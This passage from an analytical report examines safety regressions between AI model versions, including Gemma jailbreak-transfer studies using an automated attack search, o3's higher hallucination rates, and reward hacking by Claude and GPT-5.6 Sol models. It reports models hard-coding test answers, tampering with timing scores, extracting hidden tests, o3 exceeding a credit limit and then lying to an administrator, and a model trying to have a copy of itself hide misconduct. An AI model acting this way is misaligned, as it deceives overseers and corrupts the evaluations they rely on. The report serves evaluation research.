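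A developer may also accept a lower score because the failures are mild or mislabelled. This can be true, but it needs checking separately for each test, as a later investigation of GPT-5.2 Thinking showed. In April 2026 OpenAI added results on how well a monitor can detect misconduct by reading the model's written reasoning. GPT-5.2 Thinking did substantially worse than GPT-5 Thinking on two groups of tests, so staff read the individual failures. In the first group, which tests whether a model uses information from memory, the monitor had often correctly detected the model using a hint. The grader counted these detections as false alarms because it found no effect on the final answer, so a substantial part of that decline may come from the test itself. The second group tests for sandbagging, or deliberately performing below one's ability, and there the monitor's misses looked genuine.

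The severity of the remaining failures also matters. Google's description of its failures as sexually suggestive or hateful historical fiction is believable, and such passages are far less dangerous than weapon instructions. OpenAI's card doesn't describe the hate and harassment failures, which could range from a tasteless joke to a campaign of abuse against a named person.

Other layers of protection might catch unsafe output from these models. Google lists safety filtering in its products among the safeguards for 2.5 Flash. OpenAI added system-level safeguards in ChatGPT to address GPT-5.2 Instant's sexual content, and it gives extra protection to users it knows are minors. But neither company published scores with these layers switched on. OpenAI describes its added safeguards only for ChatGPT, so they may not protect people who use the model through another company's product. They also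 target sexual content and younger users, and might not reduce hate or harassment.

Finally, a model's overall score can fall even when it improves on the most serious harms. The unweighted average of GPT-5.2 Instant's 11 scores fell by only about half a point, from 0.922 to 0.916, because gains, mainly on mental health, offset about 70% of the losses. Someone who cares most about users in a mental health crisis might well choose the newer model. But serious losses can also be hard to see in an average. OpenAI says its testing suggests that the model's greater willingness to write sexual text doesn't affect content involving minors, yet the score in that category fell by 2.2 points. The change may be noise, but a developer should be least willing to assume so in this category. Google's pooled figure is even less informative, since a rise in lurid fiction and a rise in encouragement of suicide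 would look the same.

### The case against

The people who benefit from a more permissive chatbot are often not the people it harms. A novelist gets a better scene, for example, while the target of a harassing message may never have used the model. Children could also be harmed without gaining much. According to the OECD, Google was planning to open Gemini to children under 13, with parental controls, around the time its tests showed the increase in violations. OpenAI's extra protection for minors depended on knowing a user's age, and its age-prediction system was still early in its rollout.

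User satisfaction is a poor measure of whether a safety trade-off was worthwhile, because the people harmed may not be among the users who rate the model. Such a trade-off can still be fair, since needless refusals can hurt vulnerable people too.

Neither company quantified the harm from the lower safety scores, and whether such an update does more harm than good depends heavily on numbers that neither has published. Suppose that out of a million requests, 20,000 are harmless ones that the old model might refuse and 1,000 are harmful. If an update lowers needless refusals by 10 points and raises violations by 8.7 points, the increase for Gemini 2.5 Flash on text, the model answers 2,000 more harmless requests and gives 87 more harmful answers. The update then does more harm than good only if a harmful answer is, on average, more than 23 times as bad as a needless refusal. If 10,000 of the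 requests are harmful, the threshold drops to 2.3. A rude joke probably wouldn't meet the threshold of 23, but a reply that encourages suicide would far exceed it.

Neither company published a limit on how much loss it would accept, either. Google mentions launch thresholds for child safety in its cards from Gemini 3 Pro onwards, and OpenAI refers to "safety launch requirements" when discussing a test on images of self-harm, but neither gives the values. The companies may have stricter limits in private, but outsiders can't tell whether a loss was within a limit set in advance or staff decided to excuse it after seeing it. The text loss for Gemini 2.5 Flash more than doubled between April and June, and Google labelled it "non egregious" both times.

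If Google had set a fixed margin of 3 points on the automated text score, a faulty judge might have led it to block a useful model. A better rule would let the developer exceed the margin only after people had relabelled answers from both versions and found that the true loss was smaller. The developer could still correct for false positives, but would have to count them.

Commercial pressure makes after-the-fact excuses more likely. Customers notice needless refusals at once and can switch to a competitor, while a harmful answer may please the person who asked for it. Kevin Bankston, an expert on AI governance, told Fortune that Google's thin documentation for Gemini 2.5 Pro suggested "a race to the bottom on AI safety and transparency". He was criticising late and missing safety results, not the trade-off between needless refusals and harmful answers. The model cards give some support to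 the idea that companies compete on ability and not on safety. For Gemini 3.7 Flash, Google compared the model's ability with that of rivals from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta on more than a dozen tests, but compared its scores for policy violations only with those of its predecessor.

Competition doesn't affect every release the same way, however. Most Gemini Flash versions since 2.5 improved or held steady on text safety while refusing slightly more harmless requests. OpenAI later tightened refusals in a successor to Astra, which made the model somewhat less useful.

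Based on the published evidence, the release of the Gemini 2.5 Flash preview is easier to defend than that of GPT-5.2 Instant. Google could point to a large benefit, a plausible explanation for the failures and a separate set of tests that found no clear decline. OpenAI published better data, but they show that unsafe responses to hate prompts almost doubled, and OpenAI identified neither a cause nor a compensating benefit.

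### What outsiders would need to see

Each company published something that the other left out:

| Information | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5.2 Instant |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rates for both versions | No, only the difference | Yes |
| Separate scores for each kind of harm | No | Yes |
| Number of prompts | No | No |
| Effect on needless refusals | Partly, through instruction following | No |
| Share of failures that were false positives | "Overwhelmingly" false or mild | "Some", for jailbreaks only |
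| Results from separate, withheld prompts | A one-word finding | No |
| Largest acceptable loss, set in advance | No | No |

The developer already has most of the missing items and could publish them with little effort. For each category, it could give the number of prompts and how many changed from pass to fail and from fail to pass, so that readers could calculate a confidence interval for the loss. It could also pair each set of harmful prompts with harmless ones on the same subject. If the hate score fell because the model had become more willing to discuss slurs, for example, the harmless prompts would show how many more legitimate requests it answered, such as those from history teachers and novelists.

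Relabelling takes more work. People would have to sort the failures by severity as well as check a sample of both versions' answers by hand, and the developer would publish the counts. A few anonymised examples at each severity level would let readers decide whether they agree with a label such as "not egregious". Where examples would be dangerous to publish, an outside evaluator could read them instead.

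To support the claim that other safeguards compensate, the developer would need to run the same prompts through each product with the filters customers get. A chatbot app and an API may need separate results. Estimates of how often users make such requests would then help the developer estimate expected harm from the benchmark scores. OpenAI warns that error rates on its difficult conversations don't represent ordinary traffic, and Google gives no estimate of traffic.

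Commercial secrecy is a weak reason to withhold most of this. The number of prompts in a hate-speech test reveals little to a competitor or an attacker, although the prompts themselves should stay private. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, called Google's brief summary of its tests on that model much better than nothing but still "rather unacceptable" for a model near the frontier. Publishing detailed results does attract headlines about regressions, as Google found in April 2025, and a company that publishes less may avoid them. Requiring all developers to report the same details would remove that advantage.

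When a developer releases a model with a known regression and promises to investigate, as OpenAI did with the jailbreaks on illicit activity, it could also report the cause in the next model's card and rerun the same prompts on the new model, the weakened one and the one before that. Comparing the new model only with the weakened one could make a partial recovery look like progress.

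## Gemma: replaying attacks across successive open-weight models

Outsiders usually can't rerun old versions of Gemini or ChatGPT to check the published figures. But anyone can download and keep Google's open-weight Gemma models, so independent researchers can run the same tests on every generation.

In *Cross-Generational Transfer of Adversarial Attacks Reveals Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment in LLMs*, Mitra (2026) tested four generations this way and reported that Gemma 3 was much easier to jailbreak than Gemma 2, while Gemma 4 was the hardest of all. Mitra later revised the paper as *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026). Gemma 3 was still the weakest and Gemma 4 the strongest, but most of the numbers and some of the conclusions changed.

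### From search to transfer matrix

The search program takes harmful requests from HarmBench, a public collection of 400, and disguises them in different ways. It sends 50 attempts at a time to the target model, and a second model scores the answers. The program then alters and recombines the highest-scoring attacks for the next round. After 200 rounds, it has made about 10,000 attempts.

Automated attackers tend to repeat a few tricks. To prevent this, *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety* (Mitra, 2026) uses an archive with separate slots for different kinds of attack. In the Gemma study the archive has 288 slots, one for each combination of disguise and type of harm, and each slot keeps only the best attack of its kind.

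The attack success rate here is the share of archived attacks that work, not the share of all attempts. A rate of 34% means that about a third of the archive's filled slots held a working attack after a long search. These rates can't be compared with the per-prompt rates in system cards.

Mitra ran the search three times on each model with different random seeds, then replayed each of the 12 resulting archives on the other three generations. The results form a transfer matrix, with a row for the generation the attacks came from and a column for the generation they were tested on. The diagonal shows how well attacks work on the model they were developed against. One small judge model, Llama-3.1-8B, scored everything, so a change of judge can't explain the differences.

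### The rise with Gemma 3

| | Gemma 1 | Gemma 2 | Gemma 3 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size, in parameters (weights) | 7 billion | 9 billion | 12 billion | 31 billion |
| Searched attacks, not refused | 59.4% | 45.5% | 68.7% | 33.9% |
| Searched attacks, harmful answer | 21.3% | 19.0% | 33.7% | 12.3% |
| Cybercrime, harmful answer | 70.4% | 47.2% | 83.3% | 1.9% |
| Misinformation, harmful answer | 7.4% | 16.7% | 79.6% | 52.8% |
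| HarmBench requests without a search, harmful answer | 5.2% | 5.2% | 11.3% | 4.6% |

The first version of the paper counted an attack as successful whenever the model didn't refuse. By that count, the headline success rates were 45.5% for Gemma 2, 68.7% for Gemma 3 and 33.9% for Gemma 4. For misinformation, they were 29%, 99% and 77%. But many of the answers counted as successes were harmless. In the copyright category, every attack succeeded in all three generations by the old count, but only 16% to 34% drew harmful answers. The revised paper counts an attack as successful only if the model doesn't refuse and its answer is harmful.

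Mitra originally reported a p-value of 0.030 for the rise from Gemma 2 to Gemma 3, which is too low to be possible with three runs per model. Three runs for each of two models give six success rates, which can be divided into two groups of three in 20 ways. If the models were equally robust, each division would be equally likely. In the most extreme result, all three rates for one model exceed all three for the other. Two of the 20 divisions fit that description, one for each model, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/20, or 0.10. Mitra traced the 0.030 to a coding error and now makes no claim of significance. The first version already contained a warning sign, because it reported the fall from Gemma 3 to Gemma 4 as not significant even though that change was larger and its rates varied less between runs.

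The rise did reach that most extreme result, as all three Gemma 3 runs gave rates (32.9% to 35.2%) above the highest Gemma 2 run. But the Gemma 2 runs ranged from 9.7% to 30.6%, so a tester who ran each search once might have compared 30.6% with 32.9% and concluded that little had changed.

The table's last row gives better statistical evidence. Mitra also sent the 400 HarmBench requests to each model without any search, and harmful answers rose from 5.2% with Gemma 2 to 11.3% with Gemma 3. In a rough unpaired calculation that treats the requests as independent, chance would produce a gap that large about 0.2% of the time. This static test found the regression, although the paper claims that static benchmarks would miss it entirely.

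The cause is uncertain. Gemma 3 was the first generation that could process images, and Mitra suspects that the changes to its architecture disturbed its safety training on text. Gemma 4 also processes images and is the safest of the four, so image processing doesn't inevitably cause such a loss. Google may also have changed the training data or the later stages of training. Greater ability could contribute too, since a more capable model gives the search more to exploit. The study tested one model per generation, each larger than the last, so it can't separate the effects of generation and size.

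### What the second judge changed

Mitra had a larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, rejudge 52 stored responses that had received high scores. The small judge had called 46 of them harmful, and the larger one agreed on 34, or 74%. The two agreed on 18 of 21 in cybercrime, 6 of 9 in misinformation and 5 of 10 in copyright. They agreed 96.2% of the time on whether a response was a refusal. Their kappa on harm was only 0.15, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa tends to be low when almost all items fall into one class, as they did here, so the 74% is probably the more useful figure.

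The copyright results are therefore the least reliable. For misinformation, if a third of the harmful labels were wrong in every generation, the rates for Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 would drop to about 11% and 53%, still a very large rise. But nine responses are too few to tell whether the small judge made the same share of errors on each generation. The cybercrime labels were more reliable, but the search results there varied widely, with three runs on Gemma 2 giving 11%, 81% and 50%.

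### What a replayed attack can show

In Mitra's set-up, replaying an attack took about 8 minutes, while a search took about 4 hours. Replaying is also the right test for a vulnerability that a developer believes it has fixed. If an attack worked on Gemma 1, failed on Gemma 2 and works again on Gemma 3, a known vulnerability has returned, and proving this takes no new search.

A low success rate on replay proves much less, as the results for Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 show:

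| Share of attacks that drew a harmful answer | Run on Gemma 2 | Run on Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks found on Gemma 2 | 19.0% | between 4.5% and 6.7% |
| Attacks found on Gemma 3 | 7.9% at most | 33.7% |

A new search shows that Gemma 3 is less robust than Gemma 2, but a tester with only the Gemma 2 archive would see the success rate fall from 19% to about 5% and conclude that Gemma 3 was far more robust. The archive makes the newer model look better because its attacks were selected for their success against Gemma 2, and some depended on quirks of that model. Any other model, better or worse, would probably resist most of them. Even models trained by the same recipe can be vulnerable to different jailbreaks, so a low transfer rate alone is not evidence of progress.

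Only a new search can find a weakness that nobody has recorded. To compare two versions fairly, testers have to search both with the same program and the same number of attempts, then compare the results, which are the two figures on the table's diagonal. They should also replay the new attacks on the old version. An attack that works on both versions exposes an old weakness that earlier testers missed, not a regression. An attack that works only on the new version is a negative flip for that exact prompt, though a slightly different wording might have worked on the old version too.

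Replaying attacks found on a third model is a fairer way to compare two versions, because the attacks weren't developed against either one. Mitra initially reported that attacks from other generations got past Gemma 3's refusals 44% to 46% of the time and Gemma 4's 14% to 18% of the time, and concluded that Gemma 4's improvement extended beyond particular attacks. When only harmful answers are counted, the rates fall to 4.5% to 6.7% for Gemma 3 and 1.4% to 2.8% for Gemma 4. Gemma 4 still does better, but Mitra now regards this as weaker evidence of a general improvement, because harmful attacks rarely transfer between any two generations.

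### Why a fixed set of jailbreaks wears out

Suppose a developer has 1,000 stored attacks, and 200 of them work on its current model. It trains the next version to refuse these attacks, and only 10 still work. If the version after that is twice as easy to jailbreak by new methods, the number of stored attacks that work might only rise from 10 to 12, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The stored set can no longer reliably detect a regression because training has made almost all of its attacks fail.

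A set of stored attacks also becomes a weaker test over time even if no one trains on it, since some attacks will fail on a successor simply because it differs from the model they were tuned to. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) note in *SoK*, a survey of jailbreak methods, that human-designed attacks often reuse fixed patterns, which makes them easier to detect. A filter that recognises one of these patterns could block hundreds of stored attacks at once and still miss an attack built differently.

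High scores on standard test sets can therefore be a poor guide to how well a model holds up under attack. In *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5.2 gave safe responses 91.6% of the time on standard safety benchmarks but 54.3% under established jailbreak attacks. Gemini 3 Pro fell from 88.1% to 41.2%, and ByteDance's Doubao 1.8 from 82.1% to 31.4%. Part of each drop reflects harder prompts, so these figures don't measure ageing directly. But Gemini's lead over Doubao grew from 6 points on the benchmarks to nearly 10 under attack, which a developer tracking only benchmark scores would have missed.

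Developers still have good reason to keep old attacks, as OpenAI does, to check that past fixes still work. Searching for new attacks at each release and comparing their success rate with that of the stored attacks would show how outdated the stored set has become.

New searches can also become less informative. Mitra's program invents new disguises, but the requests underneath come from HarmBench, which has been public since 2024. If a developer had trained a model on those requests, both the search and the plain test would make the model look safer than it is on other harmful subjects. Testers therefore need to replace both the requests and the disguises.

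### Other comparisons across releases

Fixed prompts can still reveal a regression if developers haven't trained on them. Ford and colleagues compared four models with their successors using 726 prompts. Half the prompts combined text with an image, and each of these had a text-only version. In the first phase, 17 raters scored the older models' answers for harm on a five-point scale, and in the second, 12 raters scored the successors' answers. The raters gave 82,256 ratings in total, without knowing which model had written which answer.

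The paper's text and its full table give different success rates for text-only attacks on GPT-4o in the first phase. The text gives 4.3%, so GPT-5's 26% would be a sixfold rise. The table gives 30%, so GPT-5 would be slightly better. The table is more believable because its figures match the overall changes the paper reports.

| Attack success rate, from the full table | Text only | With image | Overall |
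|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → GPT-5 | 30% → 26% | 9% → 27% | 19% → 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 → 4.5 | 12% → 20% | 5% → 19% | 9% → 19% |
| Pixtral 12B → Large | 63% → 60% | 61% → 50% | 62% → 55% |
| Qwen VL Plus → Omni | 31% → 33% | 47% → 35% | 39% → 34% |

In these figures, GPT regressed only on prompts with images, while Claude became weaker on prompts both with and without them. Pixtral and Qwen improved, which suggests that the declines weren't simply due to stricter raters in the second phase, since stricter raters would have affected the results for all four successors.

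The newer GPT and Claude models refused less often. This may explain part of their regression, because a model that attempts more requests has more chances to give a harmful answer. It would also be consistent with an attempt to make the models less likely to refuse, as Google described for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The size of the drop is unclear. Ford and colleagues write that the Claude models refused most often in both phases, but in their table of estimated refusal rates, GPT-4o's rate is far higher than Claude's.

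PandaGuard, a testing framework by Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), covers far more models. They ran 19 attack methods on 49 models, using 100 harmful requests. The differences between models were larger among recent releases, and newer models were not consistently safer. For example, they found that Alibaba's Qwen3 could do worse than the older Qwen2.5. However, they give no matched pair of figures for this decline, and they also found that larger models in a generation tend to be safer, so a small Qwen3 model could look worse than a large Qwen2.5 model partly because of its size.

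PandaGuard falls between replay and a full search. Some of its methods adapt to the target's answers, but the same small model, Llama-3.1-8B, always generates the attack prompts. This keeps the comparison fair, though using a stronger attacker might change how the models rank. Shen and colleagues also encountered Mitra's counting problem. A judge that only looked for refusals gave much higher success rates than judges that assessed harm, and its agreement with them was only slightly better than chance (kappa between 0.07 and 0.13).

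### How a family can be stable and still regress

These regressions seem to conflict with the audit by Al Hasan and Biswas, which found refusal behaviour more stable within model families than between them. But the audit used standard prompts, whereas a search is designed to find a model's weakest points, which can change even when its typical behaviour doesn't. The standard prompts may also have been too easy to reveal a difference, since the Llama models almost never gave harmful answers to the hateful prompts.

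Prompts aren't the whole explanation, because Gemma 3 also regressed on HarmBench requests that no search had altered. "More stable within families" is a relative claim, however. In one of the audit's tests, harmful answers ranged from 0% with Falcon-3-7B to 29.7% with DeepSeek-R1-7B. Beside a spread that wide, Gemma's range of 4.6% to 11.3% would look stable, although Gemma 3's rate was more than twice Gemma 2's. (The prompts and judges differed, so this comparison only illustrates the scale.)

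Ford and colleagues' data show both patterns. The families ranked the same in each phase, with Claude having the lowest overall attack success rate, followed by GPT, Qwen and Pixtral. The gap between best and worst narrowed from 53 percentage points to 36, as the two safest families got worse and the other two improved. The earlier results would have helped a customer choose between Claude and Pixtral, but Anthropic could not have used them to estimate the robustness of Claude Sonnet 4.5, against which about twice as many attacks succeeded as against its predecessor.

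## OpenAI o3 and the Claude models: false statements and reward hacking between versions

A new version can also become less honest without anyone attacking it. In April 2025 OpenAI released o3, a model that reasons at length before answering. On a test of facts about people, o3 made false claims about twice as often as its predecessor, o1. Anthropic's Claude models have a more mixed record on reward hacking, which is harder to interpret because Anthropic revised its tests over time.

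### More right answers and more wrong ones

PersonQA is an OpenAI test of questions about people and publicly available facts. SimpleQA contains about 4,000 short factual questions on many subjects. The *OpenAI o3 and o4-mini System Card* (OpenAI, 2025) reports results on both.

| | o1 | o3 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| PersonQA, accuracy | 47% | 59% | 36% |
| PersonQA, hallucination rate | 16% | 33% | 48% |
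| SimpleQA, accuracy | 47% | 49% | 20% |
| SimpleQA, hallucination rate | 44% | 51% | 79% |

OpenAI had expected o4-mini to do badly, because smaller models know less about the world. It attributed o3's result to the model making more claims overall, and so more correct and more incorrect ones, but said the cause needed more research.

The figures fit this explanation. If OpenAI had calculated both rates only on the questions a model answered, they would add up to 100%. For o1, they add up to less on both tests, so they are probably shares of all questions, and the remainder is questions the model declined to answer.

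| Per 100 PersonQA questions | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47 | 16 | 37 |
| o3 | 59 | 33 | 8 |
| Change | +12 | +17 | −29 |

o3 may have done exactly as well as o1 on the 63 questions that o1 answered, and also answered 29 more, getting 12 of them right. The share of answers that were wrong would still rise from 25% for o1 to 36% for o3, since o1 had presumably skipped the questions it was least sure of. On SimpleQA, o1 left only about 9 questions in 100 unanswered, which may be why the hallucination rate rose less there.

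This explains the increase, but it is still a regression, because o3 had become worse at declining questions it couldn't answer correctly. Which model is better overall depends on how heavily false claims are penalized. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses *k* points, o1 scores 47 − 16*k* and o3 scores 59 − 33*k*, so o1 scores higher once *k* exceeds 12/17, or about 0.7. o3 is better for a pub quiz, where wrong answers lose no points, but an employer asking about a job applicant's past should set *k* far above 1, which makes o1 the better choice.

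The rise from 16% to 33% is unlikely to be due to chance. In a rough unpaired calculation, it would be statistically significant with only about 50 questions. Willison (2025) doubted that the result deserved dozens of headlines and noted that OpenAI seemed to have shared no further details of PersonQA.

Other kinds of dishonesty did not increase. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, found that o3 and o4-mini scored lower than o1 on its tests of scheming, though they still deceived people at times. In one scenario, the model was instructed not to change a limit of 100 computing credits. It raised the limit to 500, then told an administrator that it had stayed within the original limit.

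OpenAI has since measured false statements in other ways. GPT-5.2 Thinking invented answers about missing charts more often than GPT-5.1 Thinking, while GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented finished work less often than GPT-5.5. Because neither test continues the PersonQA series, the results don't show whether the later models are as cautious as o1 was.

### How training can reward cheating

METR, a research nonprofit that assesses dangerous AI capabilities, detected reward hacking in roughly 1% of o3's task attempts, but the rate varied greatly between tasks. One task was to make an operation on a graphics chip run faster. OpenAI reports that o3 tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 runs of this task, for example by replacing the timing functions so that they would record an implausibly short time.

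Reinforcement learning on tasks that a computer can check, such as writing code that must pass tests, may encourage this. *Your AIs don't do what you want this is really bad*, a LessWrong essay, explains that training selects for policies that score well with graders, which may differ from doing what the user asked.

Suppose a coding problem is so hard that honest attempts pass its tests 10% of the time, while attempts that cheat by hard-coding the expected answers pass 90% of the time. If the model cheats in 50 of its first 1,000 attempts, about 95 honest attempts and 45 cheating attempts will pass. If training reinforces each kind of attempt in proportion to how many passed, about 32% of the next round's attempts will be cheating (45 out of 140), and about 81% of the round after that.

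A monitor that gives detected cheats a score of zero may not be enough. If it catches 80% of them, cheating still pays off 18% of the time, compared with 10% for honest work, so training continues to favour it. The monitor has to catch about 89% to remove the advantage. On a harder problem that honest attempts solve only 1% of the time, it has to catch about 99%. A developer that moves to harder tasks therefore needs a better monitor just to stop cheating from spreading. (Real training is more complicated, but the same pressure exists whenever cheating scores better than honest work.)

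*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), an overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes current agents that hard-code solutions, exploit the tests and reason explicitly about fooling the grader. Some do this despite instructions not to, even while referring to those instructions in their reasoning.

### Claude from Sonnet 3.7 to Opus 4.7

Reward hacking was clear in Claude Sonnet 3.7, released in early 2025, which tended to write the expected answer into a program when it couldn't pass a test legitimately. Anthropic wrote in its Claude 4 system card of May 2025 that this tendency was particularly pronounced compared with the later version of Claude Sonnet 3.5, which means Sonnet 3.7 had regressed. As with GPT-4o's flattery, there is no published measure of the regression, because Anthropic developed its reward hacking tests in response to this behaviour and its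 comparison tables start with Sonnet 3.7.

There are three kinds of tests. The first uses difficult coding problems on which earlier models had cheated. A classifier labels each solution, and hidden tests check whether the program works on cases the model hasn't seen. The second uses tasks that Anthropic made impossible, for instance by planting a bug in a test, so the model can either report the problem or cheat. Anthropic runs these tasks both with minimal instructions and with a request not to hard-code answers. The third counts cheating in the training environments.

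The impossible tasks are the most useful for tracking changes across the series, because recent models almost never cheat on the first kind. The 2025 figures below come from the Claude 4 card, Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025) for Opus 4.1, and its *System Cards* (2025) for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The figures for Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, a model from Anthropic's more capable Mythos class, come from *Reward Hacking*, an online summary of the Mythos Preview card. Those for Opus 4.7 come from the website All Things How.

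| New version | Compared with | Cheating, minimal instructions | Cheating, told not to hard-code | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4, May 2025 | Sonnet 3.7 | 78% → 51% | 80% → 7% | Original |
| Opus 4, May 2025 | Sonnet 3.7 | 78% → 51% | 80% → 19% | Original |
| Opus 4.1, August 2025 | Opus 4 | 51% → 52% (rise) | 19% → 18% | Original |
| Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | Sonnet 4 | 70% → 53% | 28% → 20% | Revised |
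| Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Opus 4.1 | 80% → 55% | 45% → 35% | Revised |
| Opus 4.6, 2026 | Opus 4.5 | 55% → 45% | 35% → 37.5% (rise) | Possibly changed again |
| Mythos Preview, 2026 | Opus 4.6 | 45% → 37.5% | 37.5% → 20% | As for Opus 4.6 |
| Opus 4.7, 2026 | Opus 4.6 | 45% → 45% | 37.5% → 12.5% | Probably as for Opus 4.6 |

Whether a version counts as a regression can depend on which earlier model it is compared with. Opus 4.5 cheated less than Opus 4.1, the previous model in its line. But when asked not to hard-code, Opus 4.5 cheated on 35% of impossible tasks, compared with 20% for Sonnet 4.5, which had come out two months earlier. Anthropic acknowledged that Opus 4.5 was less responsive to the instruction.

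That loss may be due to chance. Anthropic's summary tables give no sample size for the impossible tasks, but every rate from the revised test is a multiple of 2.5%, allowing for rounding, which would fit 40 scored attempts per model. If so, Sonnet 4.5 cheated on 8 tasks and Opus 4.5 on 14. An unpaired test gives a p-value of about 0.13. A paired test would find the difference significant only if Opus 4.5 cheated on all 8 of the tasks Sonnet 4.5 cheated on and 6 others (p = 0.03). If it cheated on 7 of those 8 and 7 others, the p-value would be 0.07. With 40 attempts per model, most differences under about 20 percentage points could be noise.

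With minimal instructions, Opus 4.7 cheated as often as Opus 4.6, but when both were asked not to cheat, Opus 4.7 cheated only a third as often. On impossible tasks that involve operating a computer through its screen, the request seemed to backfire for Opus 4.6, whose rate was 24.0% without it and 31.6% with it, while Mythos Preview's rate fell from 13.3% to 3.8%.

The coding test may have changed again before 2026. *Section 4a*, another online summary of the Mythos Preview card, reports that the model hacked less than all previous models on impossible coding problems. Yet Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, had cheated on 30% of the revised impossible tasks with minimal instructions, less than Mythos Preview's 37.5%. Either the test had changed or "all previous models" meant only the models it was compared with. The comparison between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 is therefore the least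 reliable in the table.

Anthropic's assessments of its later models are broader. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 rates the model's alignment risk as very low, though higher than that of earlier Sonnet models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, an upgrade to Opus 4.8, reports no new concerning alignment properties. These assessments can't be used to continue a series of cheating rates, because a model could cheat on twice as many coding tasks without showing any new kind of misconduct, and a more capable model could pose more risk while cheating less. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique published on LessWrong, argues that Anthropic's reassurance about that model sometimes goes further than the evidence supports, and that Anthropic gave too little attention to a regression in the model's resistance to attack during computer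 use.

### What Anthropic changed in training

For the Claude 4 models, Anthropic improved its classifiers for detecting cheating during training and instructed human reviewers to look for it. It also closed loopholes in the training tasks and made their instructions match what the reward measured. If the instructions ask for a general solution but the reward depends only on the visible tests, the model learns to ignore the instructions. Anthropic ran its new reward hacking tests throughout training so it could respond before the final version.

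Anthropic attributes most of Sonnet 4.5's further improvement to more robust training tasks and reward structures, along with monitoring that let it react quickly. This is consistent with the calculation above, in which cheating declines once it scores worse than honest work. But Anthropic made these changes together, so we can't tell from the falling rates how much each one contributed.

Since the Claude 4 models, Anthropic has also used inoculation prompting on many of its coding tasks. The training prompt describes reward hacking as acceptable in that setting. The aim is to keep a model that learns to exploit a faulty test from also learning that breaking rules is normal. Anthropic presents this as a way to limit the wider damage from hacks it fails to prevent, since preventing all of them is difficult.

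These measures haven't removed the problem. *Anthropic has some alignment problems*, a 2026 commentary, reports that Anthropic paused its highest-risk reinforcement learning and links the pause to what the models were learning to do from the training data.

### One model, three time horizons

Cheating can also distort measurements of ability. METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long humans take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR counted an attempt as cheating if the model exploited a bug in the test environment or used a strategy that the task disallowed. In some attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal a task's secret tests. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model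 it had evaluated with the same agent set-up.

| How METR counts cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all (attempts discarded) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | – |

The estimates differ so much because the time horizon is the task length at which the success rate crosses 50%, and that rate depends on how cheating is scored. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks that take a person two days. It solves four honestly, cheats on four and fails two. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 67% if the tester discards those attempts and 80% if cheating counts as success. Two-day tasks are therefore beyond its horizon by the first rule and within it by the other two. Discarding the cheating attempts also left METR with no data for several of its most informative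 long tasks, which is why the interval is so wide.

METR doesn't consider any of the three a robust measurement. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that, by METR's usual rule, GPT-5.6 Sol is about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. That rule is reasonable for measuring how much honest work the model delivers, but it understates the model's ability if the model cheats on tasks it could have solved properly. A successor that had only stopped cheating could then appear much more capable.

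The error matters most when a developer argues that a model is safe because its abilities are limited. METR did conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol couldn't fully automate AI research, but it relied on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. (OpenAI also had the right to review and approve METR's post. METR reports that this led to no change in its conclusions.)

METR also says it might worry more if later models showed much less misbehavior, because they could have learned to avoid detection. It was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly enough for OpenAI to notice. OpenAI had already reported cases in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misconduct. A regression suite can't show by itself whether a model cheats less or hides its cheating better, because either would lower its score.

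### Which trends survive on identical tests

OpenAI's comparison of o3 with o1 is the simplest to check because OpenAI gave both models the same questions. As usual, it tested the latest version of the older model, but that could hardly account for a doubling. SimpleQA results changed in the same direction, and the 7-point rise is far larger than chance would produce with about 4,000 questions.

Anthropic changed its reward hacking tests between Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5. It added coding problems on which the Claude 4 models had cheated, fixed bugs in the hidden tests, and moved the impossible tasks from Claude Code, its coding tool, to a simpler set-up. Anthropic warned that all the new rates were higher but wrote that comparisons between models had not changed. It retested four older models, so readers can check that claim.

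| Cheating rate | Sonnet 3.7 | Sonnet 4 | Opus 4 | Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding problems, classifier: original | 44% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| Coding problems, classifier: revised | 64% | 14% | 16% | 14% |
| Coding problems, hidden tests: original | 23% | 12% | 13% | 14% |
| Coding problems, hidden tests: revised | 41% | 5% | 6% | 7% |
| Impossible, minimal instructions: original | 78% | 51% | 51% | 52% |
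| Impossible, minimal instructions: revised | 85% | 70% | 85% | 80% |
| Impossible, told not to hard-code: original | 80% | 7% | 19% | 18% |
| Impossible, told not to hard-code: revised | 85% | 28% | 30% | 45% |

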